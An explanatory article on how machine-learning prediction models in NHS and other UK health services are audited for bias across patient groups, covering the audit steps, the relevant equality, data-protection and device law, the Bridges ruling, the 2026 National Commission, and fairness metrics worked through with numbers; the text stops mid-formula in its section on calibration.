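# Bias auditing of machine-learning models in NHS and other health-service data: requirements, practice and gaps

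## What a bias audit of a health prediction model is

A bias audit of a health prediction model is a planned comparison, between groups of patients, of how well the model works and what decisions clinicians make based on its results. A prediction model is a formula or machine-learning system that uses a patient's data to estimate whether they have a condition now or will have an event in the future, such as a fracture on a scan or a stroke in the next ten years. Health services already use many of them. *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, by the Care Quality Commission (CQC), England's health and social care regulator, mentions finding problems in X-rays, predicting hospital admissions and spotting people at risk of falls.

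A bias audit measures a model's accuracy separately for each patient group, because a single figure for all patients can hide a bad result in a small group. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority, and a model finds 90% of the cases in the majority but only 50% in the minority. Overall it finds 860 of the 1,000, or 86%, which looks respectable. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, call this problem "hidden stratification" and list it among the reasons models that test well go wrong in clinics.

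### From the record to the prescription

QRISK3, the tool UK family doctors (GPs) use to estimate the risk of heart disease and stroke, shows the parts an auditor has to examine. For a 61-year-old woman who has never had either, the GP practice already holds some facts, perhaps her age, smoking status and last blood pressure. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatment, recommends in *Cardiovascular disease* (2023) that practices use such records to make a first estimate and give priority for a full assessment to people whose ten-year risk looks like 10% or more. At the full assessment, a clinician uses QRISK3. Its inputs include ethnicity, cholesterol, family history, steroid use and severe mental illness, according to Patient.info's *QRISK3 cardiovascular risk calculator*.

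A risk score is the number a model calculates for a patient, usually a probability. If her score is 12% and the model is right, about 12 in 100 people with entries like hers will develop heart disease or have a stroke within ten years. The score cannot show whether she will be one of them.

A service flags patients for a test, a treatment or extra care once their score reaches a decision threshold. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the threshold is 10%, so NICE recommends that her clinician offer her atorvastatin. She and her clinician should first discuss the drug's risks and benefits and what changes in diet or exercise might do, and she can decline. A patient who scores 9% may still be offered the drug, because NICE tells clinicians not to rule it out on the score alone if the patient has an informed preference for it or if the score may underestimate the patient's risk.

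The treatment threshold is a policy choice made outside the model. NICE cut it from 20% to 10% in 2014, which made 4.5 million more people eligible for statins (Pate, Emsley and van Staa, 2020). The threshold also determines which errors cause harm. If a patient's real risk is 11% and the model gives 9%, she may not be offered treatment, but if her real risk is 30% and the model gives 28%, she still qualifies. An audit that measures only the size of errors would treat these two cases alike.

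A subgroup is the set of patients who share a recorded characteristic, such as an ethnic category, or a combination of characteristics, such as women over 75 with a recorded disability. An auditor can compare only groups that the data distinguish. Ethnicity, sex and disability get most of the attention in the UK because the Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination on nine protected characteristics, including race, sex and disability. Other groups can matter just as much medically. For example, NICE warns that heart-risk tools may underestimate risk in people treated for HIV, people with severe mental illness or autoimmune disorders, and people who have recently stopped smoking.

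### Three meanings of "bias"

People use the word for three different faults.

The entries or measurements for a group's members can be wrong, or wrong more often than for other people. A model can also perform worse for one group than for others. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of genetic tools for choosing the dose of blood-thinning drugs, some of which worked well for people of European ancestry but missed gene variants common in African Americans. Finally, a group can receive worse care, when its members miss a treatment that other patients get or suffer a harm that they avoid.

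An invented GP practice shows how each fault can occur alone. Staff registered its deaf patients without an interpreter and guessed that they were all non-drinkers. The practice's heart-risk model does not use alcohol intake, so these patients' scores are as accurate as everyone else's. Before prescribing a statin, the clinician asks them about alcohol, as NICE recommends, with an interpreter present. The record is wrong about deaf patients, but the error affects neither their scores nor their treatment.

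In another case, the records are right but the model is wrong. Because its training data included few deaf people, it predicts an 8% risk of heart attack or stroke for a group of deaf patients whose actual risk is 12%. Their GPs know about the problem and offer them statins anyway, as NICE allows below the threshold. The model performs worse for deaf patients, but they get the same treatment as hearing patients at the same real risk.

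Finally, the way a practice uses a model can lead to unequal care even when the records and scores are accurate. For example, if a practice telephones everyone who scores 10% or more, deaf patients may miss the calls and be less likely to start treatment. Checking only the model would not reveal this problem.

In real cases, one fault tends to make another worse. The *Independent Review of Equity in Medical Devices* examined pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. It warned that an inaccurate reading could delay the detection of dangerously low oxygen in a patient with darker skin, and so delay referral to more intensive care. A model that used those readings would inherit the error. In its response to the review, the UK government summarised the panel's advice as being that bias can enter at any stage in the design and use of a device.

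An audit finds some of the three faults more easily than others. Comparing scores with outcomes directly reveals poor model performance. To find unequal care, the auditor must also check what happened to patients after they were scored, such as whether they received a phone call or a prescription. Wrong data are the hardest to find because the auditor usually tests the model against the same records that contain the errors, and needs a better measurement from another source to detect them.

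### The steps of an audit

Liu and colleagues set out a complete procedure for auditing medical AI, which they adapted from a general framework by Raji and colleagues. It runs from scoping through mapping, collecting documents and data, and testing to a final stage of reflection. Their audit looks for every kind of error, and they illustrate it with a model that detects hip fractures. A bias audit is narrower, but it needs most of the same groundwork. In order, the auditor has to:

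1. State the use. This covers which patients the model is for, who reads the result and what follows from it. In the hip-fracture case, detection led to admission under an orthopaedic team and, if necessary, more imaging. Liu and colleagues would also have the auditor name, at this point, any outcome so severe that it should never happen.
2. Choose the outcome, meaning the event against which to check the scores. For a heart-risk model that might be a heart attack or stroke in the patient's record within ten years. Once a model is in use, the true answer for each patient is often missing, and the auditor may have to fall back on adverse-event registers or complaints from users and be open about their limits. Even a complete record can differ from what really happened to the patient.
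3. Choose the groups, preferably before seeing any results. The list of characteristics that could matter is close to endless. Liu and colleagues start with those that studies normally report, such as age, sex and ethnicity, and add the ones that the particular task makes worrying. For a model that reads photographs of moles, skin tone would be an obvious addition.
4. Choose the measures. Two common ones are sensitivity, the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk. A model can look equal on one and unequal on another, so picking the measure afterwards invites picking the flattering one.
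5. Choose the data. The data on which the developer trained the model are a poor choice, since a deep-learning model can make almost no errors on them and still fail elsewhere. A hospital learns more from recent records of its own patients.
6. Compute each measure for each group, with its uncertainty. If a model finds 10 of the 20 cases in a small group, its real rate in such patients could plausibly lie anywhere between about 27% and 73%. Comparing many groups also throws up some gaps by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a subgroup result as a pointer to patients who may be at high risk, which a larger sample then has to confirm.
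7. Judge whether a gap matters.
8. Act on it. A developer can retrain the model, move the threshold, or change the workflow or the stated use. A hospital that bought the model can add human checks, restrict its use or withdraw it.
9. Repeat the audit, because developers update models and the patients who come through the door change.

Deciding whether a gap matters takes more judgement than the other steps. Liu and colleagues borrow a method from engineering in which the auditor scores each possible failure and ranks the failures by priority. The hip-fracture auditors scored each failure from 1 to 4 for severity, where 4 meant that it could cause injury or death, and from 1 to 4 for frequency, where 4 meant several times a day and 1 meant at most once in six months. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a measure of safety or setting a cut-off for acceptable risk.

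Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues propose that auditors ask more directly how much good a model does in each group. Their measure, subgroup net benefit, weighs the people in a group whom the model helps against those it harms or misses. They tried it on a model for offering a diabetes-prevention programme and on one for selecting people for lung cancer scans. Equal accuracy does not guarantee equal benefit, since a group with more disease has more to gain from the same model. By their account, a model that works unequally can still narrow the gap in health if the group with worse health benefits more. They also warn that attempts to make models fair often worsen results for the groups the model served well instead of improving them for the rest. This approach gives auditors no simple pass mark, because the result depends on how much harm one assigns to a missed case and to an unnecessary treatment.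 However, a clinic already makes that choice whenever it sets a threshold, and the net-benefit approach at least makes it explicit.

### Who can audit, and what they can see

Developers, hospitals, outside researchers and regulators can all audit a model, but none of them has the whole picture.

| Auditor | Usually sees | Usually does not see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Code, training data, earlier tests | What staff do with a score; how one hospital's patients differ | The model, its threshold, its stated use |
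| Hospital or GP practice | Its own patients and what staff did for them | Code and training data | Whether and how staff use the model |
| Outside researcher | Published results, sometimes large sets of patient records | The model, unless the developer publishes it or grants access | Nothing directly |
| Regulator | What companies or care providers must hand over | Everyday results in clinics | The conditions for selling a product or providing care |

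Liu and colleagues distinguish a white-box audit, in which the auditor has the model's code and internal parameters, from a black-box audit, in which the auditor can only submit cases and read the results. Companies rarely allow white-box access because they fear losing intellectual property. Liu and colleagues think black-box access gives most of the benefit. This seems right for comparing groups, because the auditor needs only a score and an outcome for each patient, and can even change one entry, such as ethnicity, to see whether the score changes. Explaining a difference between groups is harder without seeing inside the model. A datasheet, which describes how the developer collected, labelled and processed the data, can help by showing that the training data included few patients from the group in question. Liu and colleagues want developers to supply a datasheet whenever possible, and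 developers and users to share responsibility for auditing.

In the UK, official responsibility is spread over five bodies:

- The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, including software that counts as a device, across the UK.
- NICE provides guidance to improve health and social care, including thresholds like the one for statins.
- NHS England leads the health service in England. It commissioned the AI and Digital Regulations Service, a website on which regulators explain their rules to developers and buyers.
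- The CQC oversees the organisations that provide care in England. CQC does not assess or approve specific technologies, though it expects good AI to give accurate results across population groups.
- The Information Commission regulates the use of personal data. It took over from the Information Commissioner's Office, whose name older documents still carry, on 30 September 2026, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), a notice from the government's digital and culture department.

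Since 5 February 2026 the data protection regulator has been able to make an organisation commission a report from a third party, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions on new investigatory powers for Information Commissioner*. How regulators treat a model after it goes on sale may change more. In September 2025 the MHRA launched a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which reported a year later. Its central conclusion was that regulation must become more proportionate, cover a product's whole life and involve the whole health system, according to MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026). The government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026).

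## What UK law and regulators require

No UK law expressly requires anyone to audit a health model for bias. The public sector equality duty comes closest because it requires NHS bodies to take reasonable steps to find out whether a model could disadvantage people of a particular race, sex or disability status. Companies that sell models must show that their products are safe and work as intended, but the device rules do not require results by ethnic group. Neither Parliament nor any regulator has set a limit on how much sensitivity or calibration may differ between groups.

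| Law | Whom it binds | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Equality Act 2010, section 149 (public sector equality duty) | Public bodies, and others when they exercise public functions | Finding out, before and during use, how a model could affect protected groups |
| Equality Act 2010, sections 19 and 20 | Anyone who provides a service to the public | No unjustified disadvantage to a protected group; reasonable adjustments for disabled people; no duty to measure |
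| National Health Service Act 2006 | NHS England and integrated care boards | Regard to the need to reduce inequalities in access and outcomes; no mention of models |
| Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Manufacturers | Safety and performance in the intended use; no results by group |
| Post-market surveillance rules of 2024 | Manufacturers | Collecting and reporting problems after sale; no results by group |

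The Equality Act applies in England, Scotland and Wales. Northern Ireland has its own equality laws, including a similar duty on public authorities in section 75 of the Northern Ireland Act 1998.

### What NHS bodies owe patients

Section 149 of the Equality Act requires a public authority to have "due regard", in everything it does, to the need to eliminate discrimination, to advance equality of opportunity between people who share a protected characteristic and people who do not, and to foster good relations between them. NHS trusts, NHS England and integrated care boards, which plan and pay for care in each part of England, are all public authorities. The duty requires them to consider these aims but not to achieve them. A trust that carefully studies a gap in a model's performance between groups and buys the model anyway can satisfy section 149, though it may still breach another part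 of the Act.

Public bodies usually show that they have considered equality by writing equality impact assessments, which set out the likely effects of a decision on each group. The government writes them for its own bills. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026), for example, summarises the assessments for a bill then before Parliament. Regulations require public bodies to assess impact in Scotland and Wales but not in England. An English trust with no written record would still struggle to convince a court that it had considered equality.

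The ban on indirect discrimination in section 19 of the Equality Act 2010 concerns a rule's effects. An organisation discriminates indirectly when it applies the same rule to everyone, the rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation cannot show that the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Suppose a trust sends patients for an urgent scan when a model's score passes a threshold, and the model finds 90% of cancers in white patients and 50% in Black patients. The threshold is the same for everyone, but a Black patient with cancer is far more likely to go without an urgent scan.

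Figures from a bias audit would be strong evidence in an indirect discrimination claim. *Essop v Home Office* (2017) concerned a civil service test that older and ethnic-minority candidates passed less often, for reasons nobody had established. The Supreme Court held that claimants do not have to explain why a rule disadvantages their group, and that statistics can establish that it does. By the same reasoning, a trust could not defend itself by saying that nobody knows why its model misses more cancers in Black patients.

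The trust could still try to justify the rule. Finding cancer sooner is a legitimate aim, so the dispute would be about whether the rule is a proportionate way to achieve it. The questions would be whether the model found more cancers in both groups than doctors had found without it, and whether the trust could have kept the benefit and reduced the disadvantage, for example by having a second doctor review the patients for whom the model works badly. A trust can only answer these questions if it has measured the gap between the groups.

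The Act also requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. Providers must anticipate what disabled people in general will need rather than wait for a complaint. The practice that telephones everyone with a high heart-risk score would have to offer deaf patients a text message or an interpreter. A clinic that uses speech software to take patients' histories would need another method for patients whose speech the software cannot recognise.

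A patient who suffers indirect discrimination, or for whom a service fails to make adjustments, can sue for damages, but nobody can sue for damages over a breach of the equality duty itself. A person affected by a breach can ask the High Court for judicial review, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the regulator for the Act, can take action. An audit that finds a gap gives claimants evidence, so a cautious manager might prefer not to audit. The equality duty removes most of that incentive for public bodies, because failing to audit can itself be unlawful. A private clinic that treats only private patients has no such duty, so the incentive remains.

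The National Health Service Act 2006, as amended, also requires NHS England and integrated care boards to have regard to the need to reduce inequalities in people's access to health services and in the outcomes they get. This duty reaches further than the Equality Act because it covers causes of health inequality, such as poverty, that are not protected characteristics. Trusts have a looser duty to consider the wider effects of their decisions, including on inequalities. All these duties are general enough that a body could comply without calculating a model's sensitivity by group.

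### The Bridges case

The equality duty gained practical force for algorithms in August 2020, when the Court of Appeal ruled on face-recognition software that South Wales Police had been trialling. The software compared faces from a live camera feed with a watchlist, deleted those that did not match and alerted officers to those that did, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary* (2020). Edward Bridges challenged its use in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and outside an arena in March 2018. Among other complaints, he argued that the police had never found out whether the software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities.

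In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), Edward Bridges argued that South Wales Police had breached the public sector equality duty in its use of facial recognition software. He did not claim that the software was biased, and the Divisional Court saw "an air of unreality" in his argument because there was no firm evidence of a problem. The Court of Appeal said this "put the cart before the horse". The duty exists so that a public authority does not overlook information it ought to consider. If the information is missing, the authority has to take reasonable steps to get it.

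The police made several arguments that a hospital would probably make too, including that no officer acted on an alert until a human had checked the match. The court held that this check did not discharge the duty, partly because people also make mistakes, especially in recognising strangers. A trust should therefore not expect to answer a question about bias by saying that a radiologist looks at every scan.

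They also had statistics from a police officer who had reviewed 290 alerts. Of the 188 alerts for men, 124 (66%) were false, and of the 102 for women, 84 (82%) were false. Nearly everyone who set off an alert, true or false, was "white north European". The officer concluded that he had seen no bias by sex or ethnicity.

The court found that he had used the wrong numbers. His figures covered only people who had triggered an alert, not all the men and women, or all the people of each ethnicity, who had walked past the cameras. If, to use invented totals, 10,000 men and 10,000 women had passed, the software would have wrongly flagged 1.24% of the men and 0.84% of the women. If only 4,000 women had passed, it would have wrongly flagged 2.1% of them. The judges accepted that the police could not know the real totals, because the system deleted unmatched faces to protect people's privacy, but said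 that the software could still have a built-in bias that someone needed to test for. A hospital has less excuse, because it normally keeps a record of every patient it has scored and can count those the model did not flag.

A manager from the manufacturer's corporate group said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but that its exact make-up was commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that bias could not be ruled out without a thorough look at who was in the training data. The court declined to settle this disagreement. It held that commercial secrecy, however understandable, did not excuse the police from a duty that they could not delegate. It also observed that the police had obtained the manager's statement to defend the court case, not to meet the duty.

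Jain's test seems stricter than an audit needs. A model can perform equally or unequally across groups whether or not its training data were balanced, and a black-box audit is enough to measure its errors. The judgment allows such an audit, because the judges criticised the police for never having checked for bias "either directly or by way of independent verification". A trust whose supplier will not reveal its training data can still test the model on its own records, or rely on a competent outsider who has done so.

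The Divisional Court had given the police credit for reviewing the matter during the trial. The Court of Appeal held that the duty is the same in a trial, and that collecting the information before or during one is, if anything, more important. Many NHS organisations first use a model in a pilot, so this may be the point that matters most to them.

The duty requires only reasonable steps, and what is reasonable depends on the context. Once a public body has properly considered the effect on equality, it decides for itself how much weight to give that effect. The court did not find the software biased, and its remedy on this point was a declaration that the police had failed to comply with the duty.

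The principles apply to section 149 in general, so they bind NHS bodies as well as police forces, but how much testing they require of a particular hospital has to be inferred. A GP practice with 8,000 patients could not usefully test a national heart-risk tool on its own records, and may reasonably be able to do no more than read the published evaluations. NHS England, or a board introducing a model across a region, has the staff and data to do more. In either case, the safest reading is that the body should ask for results by group before it starts using the model, find or commission them if the supplier has none, record its conclusions, and check the results again while the model is in use.

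The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a government unit that works on trustworthy uses of data and AI, wrote in its post *Public sector equality duty and bias in algorithms* (2020) that the Bridges ruling was likely to have significant legal implications for algorithmic decisions across the public sector. In *Proving algorithmic discrimination* (2020), the legal scholars Maxwell and Tomlinson discussed whether the government or the person affected should have to test an algorithm and prove it discriminatory. Bridges made the public body responsible for testing. This is sensible for health models, since a patient who receives one score cannot see how the model treats other patients. A claimant who alleges actual discrimination still has to bring some evidence of it, and may depend on an audit that the hospital should have done.

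### Using ethnicity and health data for an audit

To compare results by ethnicity, an auditor has to use "special category" data. The UK GDPR, the main data protection law, bars organisations from processing such data, which includes health data and racial or ethnic origin, unless one of a list of conditions applies. Sex is not special category data, so comparing results by sex raises fewer difficulties.

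Paragraph 8 of Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018 contains a condition well suited to bias audits. It allows an organisation to process data on ethnicity, health, religious or philosophical belief and sexual orientation if the processing is necessary to check whether different groups have equality of opportunity or treatment, with a view to promoting or maintaining that equality. Disability is not listed separately, so an auditor would rely on the entry for health.

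An organisation relying on the condition must have a policy document that explains how it complies with data protection principles. It may not use the condition if the processing is likely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress, and it must stop using a person's data within a reasonable time if that person objects in writing. The condition does not cover processing for decisions about a particular individual. An auditor can therefore use it to calculate how many strokes a model misses among Bangladeshi patients, but a clinic cannot use it to justify treating one of those patients differently. A model that uses ethnicity to score patients needs a different condition, normally the one for providing health care.

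Instead of paragraph 8, a trust that checks its own services can often rely on the condition for managing health services, and university researchers have a separate condition for research. Medical confidentiality also applies, separately from data protection law. An outside auditor in England or Wales who wants records that identify patients therefore needs the patients' consent or some other legal basis, such as approval under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006. Many audits avoid this problem by using records with identifying details removed, or by running the analysis inside the trust.

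For bias audits, data protection law mostly determines how to do one lawfully. It is less clear whether the law also requires one. An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing that is likely to put people at high risk, which includes large-scale use of health data. In Bridges, the Information Commissioner's barrister criticised the police assessment for ignoring racial and gender bias. The Court of Appeal found the assessment defective for another reason and treated the bias criticism as outside the ground of appeal. It did not decide whether such an assessment must address unequal accuracy.

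### What manufacturers have to show

UK law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing or monitoring disease. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 then apply in Great Britain, while Northern Ireland follows EU device rules. The 2002 regulations take their central tests, the "essential requirements", from a 1993 EU directive. A device must not compromise patients' safety or clinical condition when clinicians use it as intended. Its benefits must outweigh its risks, it must perform as the manufacturer claims, and the manufacturer must validate any software by up-to-date methods.

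Those requirements do not mention patients' ethnicity or sex. They mention disability only for the device's users, whose physical condition the designer has to consider where relevant. A strict regulator could still apply the general tests to groups. If a company claims that its model detects cancer in all adults, but the model misses half the cancers in Black adults, the model arguably does not perform as claimed. But the company writes the claim, and it can meet a target for average performance in a test population with few Black patients. The essential requirements do not oblige it to publish results by group.

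How closely anyone checks the claim depends on the device's class. For higher-risk classes, an independent company called an approved body examines the evidence before sale. In Class I, the lowest, the manufacturer of an ordinary device declares that its own product complies and registers it with the MHRA. The British classification rules put software in Class I unless a specific rule puts it in a higher class, for instance because it allows direct diagnosis. A tool that estimates someone's risk over the next ten years can therefore be in Class I even if its estimate determines who is offered treatment. In that case, nobody outside the company has to see the tool's results by ethnic group or check that they exist.

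A model that a trust builds and uses only on its own patients usually falls outside the main device requirements, which apply to products placed on the market. The equality duty is then the strongest legal reason to check it for bias. Because a trust cannot delegate this duty, Bridges implies that a manufacturer's certificate of compliance does not fulfil it for bought software, particularly if the manufacturer signed the certificate itself.

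Since June 2025, regulations made in 2024 have required manufacturers to run a post-market surveillance system for each device they sell, report serious incidents to the MHRA by fixed deadlines and look for worrying trends. The rules do not require manufacturers to analyse incidents by ethnicity, so a company that looks only at total incidents can easily miss poor performance in a small group. Doctors who find a disease months after a device missed it also rarely recognise the missed diagnosis as a device incident.

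The MHRA consulted in 2021 on replacing the 2002 regulations and proposed a higher class for much medical software. The new pre-sale rules were still in draft in 2026, so the essential requirements and the old classes still apply to a model that a hospital buys now.

### From the equity review to the National Commission

The *Independent Review of Equity in Medical Devices*, which the UK government published in March 2024, examined whether medical devices perform differently between social groups in ways that could lead to worse care, and why. Its main subject was pulse oximeters, but it also covered AI, and the panel wanted developers to be open about how diverse, complete and accurate their data were. The government said it agreed wholeheartedly that medical technology should be unbiased and equitable, but did not then create a legal duty to report the diversity of the data.

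A duty to report the demographic make-up of training data would have been a modest step. If a company reported that 3% of its training images came from Black patients, a buyer would have good reason to worry but would not know how many cancers the model misses in those patients. A duty to publish results by group would be more useful but also more expensive, because the company would have to collect enough cases from each group to produce reliable results.

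In spring 2024 the MHRA launched the AI Airlock, a "regulatory sandbox" in which companies and regulators work through difficult questions with real products under supervision. The UK government's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device* describes the Airlock as a collaboration with the NHS and the association of approved bodies, with a pilot that was due to run until spring 2025 and inform later policy. A sandbox is a good place to find out, for example, how a company could track its product's errors by ethnicity when hospitals record ethnicity differently. But it involves only a few products at a time and doesn't change anyone else's obligations.

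The larger effort was the National Commission, which MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* describes as an independent advisory group without legal powers. It gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and made its recommendations on 10 September 2026.

HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, an article on a health-technology news site, reports a recommendation that regulation should treat health equity as a critical aspect of safety and performance. This is the important recommendation for bias audits because manufacturers already have to demonstrate safety and performance. If the MHRA wrote equity into the definition of those terms, unequal results would become a product defect, and a company would need evidence by group to show that its product had no such defect. If the idea stays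 in guidance, a company could satisfy it with a written commitment to fairness. The effect will also depend on which groups a manufacturer has to test and how certain the results need to be.

Several other recommendations would make gaps easier to find, even though they are about AI in general:

- New models would get a staged authorisation, which the Commission compared to a learner driver's L-plates. A model would start under close supervision and gain fuller approval as evidence built up.
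- Manufacturers would monitor their devices throughout their working life and report on performance more regularly, including when it gets worse.
- A new classification system would deal with the "known limitations" of self-declared Class I. The Commission found that, because so many AI products take this route, regulators have a limited understanding of their risks and benefits to patients.
- Members of the public could look up safety information about a particular device, including adverse incidents.
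- Contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers would state who controls which risks.
- The MHRA would get stronger enforcement powers, including fines.

Staged authorisation could help a great deal or very little, depending on where the early stages take place. A model's first year in a hospital with few Black or South Asian patients will produce almost no evidence of how well it works for them. The MHRA would need to choose sites with this in mind, or withhold full approval for groups in whom nobody has yet tested the model. Contracts could help sooner because trusts do not have to wait for legislation. A trust can make results by ethnicity, sex and disability a condition of purchase, which would also help it meet the equality duty.

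The Commission did not settle what fair performance means. Researchers held workshops in spring 2026 with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. One principle that came out of them was that AI should not result in worse care for any group, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). "Worse" could mean worse than before or worse than other groups receive. If doctors alone find 45% of cases of a disease in every group, and with a model they find 90% in white patients and 50% in Black patients, the model passes on the first reading and fails on the second. The foreword to the Commission's report, MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), leans towards the second, stricter reading, calling for AI that narrows inequalities and does not widen them. A regulator that enforced that reading would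 have to decide whether to withhold a tool that finds more cases in Black patients because it finds even more in white patients.

The government has accepted the recommendations, but that did not by itself change the law. According to the MHRA, the government's response contains initial delivery priorities and first steps for every recommendation, and ministers have promised a coordinated approach across the UK. Fines and a new definition of a medical device would need at least new regulations. Guidance is quicker to issue, so hospitals may see new advice on equity well before manufacturers have a new legal duty.

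### Compulsory checks or proportionate rules

The NHS Race and Health Observatory, an independent body that works on ethnic inequalities in health, wants anti-racism requirements to be mandatory across AI (Bone, *Anti-racism requirements should be mandated across AI, says NHS race body*, 2026). It held a national roundtable in July 2026 and published *Towards Trustworthy, Equitable AI in the NHS* that September. The Observatory also says organisations should involve people from diverse communities early (NHS Race and Health Observatory, *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI*, 2026).

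The record since 2024 supports the Observatory on this point. The government endorsed the principle that devices should be unbiased but created no duty, and two years later the National Commission still found many AI products in the class that companies certify themselves. A compulsory requirement would also protect the firms that already test their models properly, which now pay for testing that their competitors can skip.

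Industry bodies want regulation to be proportionate to risk. The Association of British HealthTech Industries, which represents device companies, welcomed the Commission's "proportionate, predictable and lifecycle-based approach". The BioIndustry Association asked for the right safeguards at the right time. The trade association techUK wants the MHRA to set out what companies should monitor in adaptive AI, including performance drift and improper use, and wants clearer guidance on liability. It warned that fragmented responsibility creates a climate of fear.

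Among industry respondents, 65% thought the present rules too restrictive or somewhat restrictive, while 77% of public respondents thought them too loose or somewhat loose, according to HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Both groups could be partly right. A small company may find the paperwork for a low-risk tool slow and expensive, while a risk score that affects the treatment of millions of people reaches the market on its maker's own declaration. Across all respondents, 34% wanted significant reform and 35% a complete overhaul.

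Rules can in principle be proportionate and still make bias checks compulsory. The law could require every manufacturer to report results by sex, age and ethnicity where it has them and to say where it does not, and require new studies only for models whose errors could seriously hurt someone. Reporting existing results costs little. Collecting data on enough patients from small groups is expensive, and the industry has a fair point that one company may never see enough of them. NHS bodies hold records on far more patients than any single firm and already have a legal duty to consider bias, so part of that work, and its cost, will probably fall to them.

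## How unequal performance is measured

A regulator that required results by group would still have to decide which results to require. Auditors can compare groups on how well a model ranks patients, how accurate its risk estimates are, what errors it makes at the decision threshold, or how much good the resulting decisions do. If the groups have different rates of disease, a model that treats them equally on some of these measures will treat them unequally on others.

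### One model, two groups

In a hypothetical example, a model screens two groups of 1,000 patients for a disease that 200 patients in group A and 100 in group B have. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the patients who have the disease and 20% of those who do not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): disease, flagged | 160 | 80 |
| False negatives (FN): disease, not flagged | 40 | 20 |
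| False positives (FP): no disease, flagged | 160 | 180 |
| True negatives (TN): no disease, not flagged | 640 | 720 |

Five common measures need nothing more than these counts and the number of patients in the group, N.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 50% | 31% |
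| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / N | 32% | 26% |
| Net benefit at a 20% threshold | (TP − FP × 0.20/0.80) / N | 0.12 | 0.035 |

Sensitivity is the natural choice when the main harm is a missed case, but it does not count false alarms, so a clinic could reach 100% in every group by flagging everyone. A model that flags nobody has a perfect false positive rate of 0%, because that rate does not count missed cases. A model satisfies "equalised odds" if both rates are the same in every group, and "equal opportunity" if sensitivity is. The model that flags nobody satisfies both, since its sensitivity and false positive rate are 0% in every group.

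The model fails on positive predictive value. Half the flagged patients in group A have the disease, against fewer than a third in group B, so a flagged patient in group B is more likely to have an unnecessary scan. Positive predictive value leaves out the patients the model missed, and a developer can usually raise it by flagging only the most obvious cases. It also falls as a disease gets rarer, even if the model works as before. In *From preconception risk to perinatal outcomes*, a UK model for depression around pregnancy left 72% to 75% of unaffected pregnancies unflagged (its specificity), but only 20% to 30% of the pregnancies it flagged involved a depressive episode.

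Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group. Here the shares differ by six percentage points. A perfect model would have a larger gap, of ten points, because it would flag 20% of group A and 10% of group B. Demographic parity does not depend on who is actually ill, so it is a poor test when disease rates differ but a useful one when the auditor distrusts the recorded outcome. A more careful version compares only patients who are alike in some medically relevant way, such as having the same other illnesses.

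Net benefit puts both kinds of error on one scale. A clinic that treats patients at a predicted risk of 20% or more accepts four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each false positive counts as a quarter of a true positive. In group A, 160 true positives minus 40 for false positives gives a net benefit of 120 per 1,000 patients (0.12), equivalent to finding 120 cases with no false positives. In group B, 80 minus 45 gives 35 per 1,000 (0.035). Much of the difference arises because the disease is less common in group B, where even a perfect model could not exceed 0.10, compared with 0.20 in group A. The difference in net benefit alone therefore does not prove bias.

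### Judging the scores

All five measures depend on the clinic's threshold. Two others, ranking ability (AUROC) and calibration, use the scores themselves. To compute them for the example, suppose the model gives a score of 41.4% to every patient it flags and 4.2% to everyone else. Those are the actual rates of disease among flagged and unflagged patients when the two groups are pooled, so the scores are right on average across all 2,000 patients.

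Within a group, AUROC is the chance that a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random patient without it, with a tie counting as half. In both groups the model ranks 64% of such pairs correctly and ties on another 32%, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. For a given set of patients, AUROC depends only on the order of their scores, so doubling every score in group B would leave its AUROC unchanged but put far more of its patients over a fixed threshold. AUROC also depends on the mix of patients. Ranking people aged 40 to 90 by heart risk is easier than ranking people who are all about 60, so a group with a narrow age range can have a lower AUROC even if all its scores are accurate.

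One of the two ways auditors usually check calibration is the observed-to-expected ratio. This is the number of patients who have the disease divided by the number the model predicts, which is the sum of all patients' scores. The model predicts 161 cases in group A, which has 200, and 139 in group B, which has 100. The ratios are 1.24 and 0.72, so the model underestimates risk in group A and overestimates it in group B, although its total for the two groups together is correct.

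The calibration slope shows whether the scores are spread out correctly. The auditor converts each score to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease, and fits

log-odds of disease = a + b × log-odds of the score

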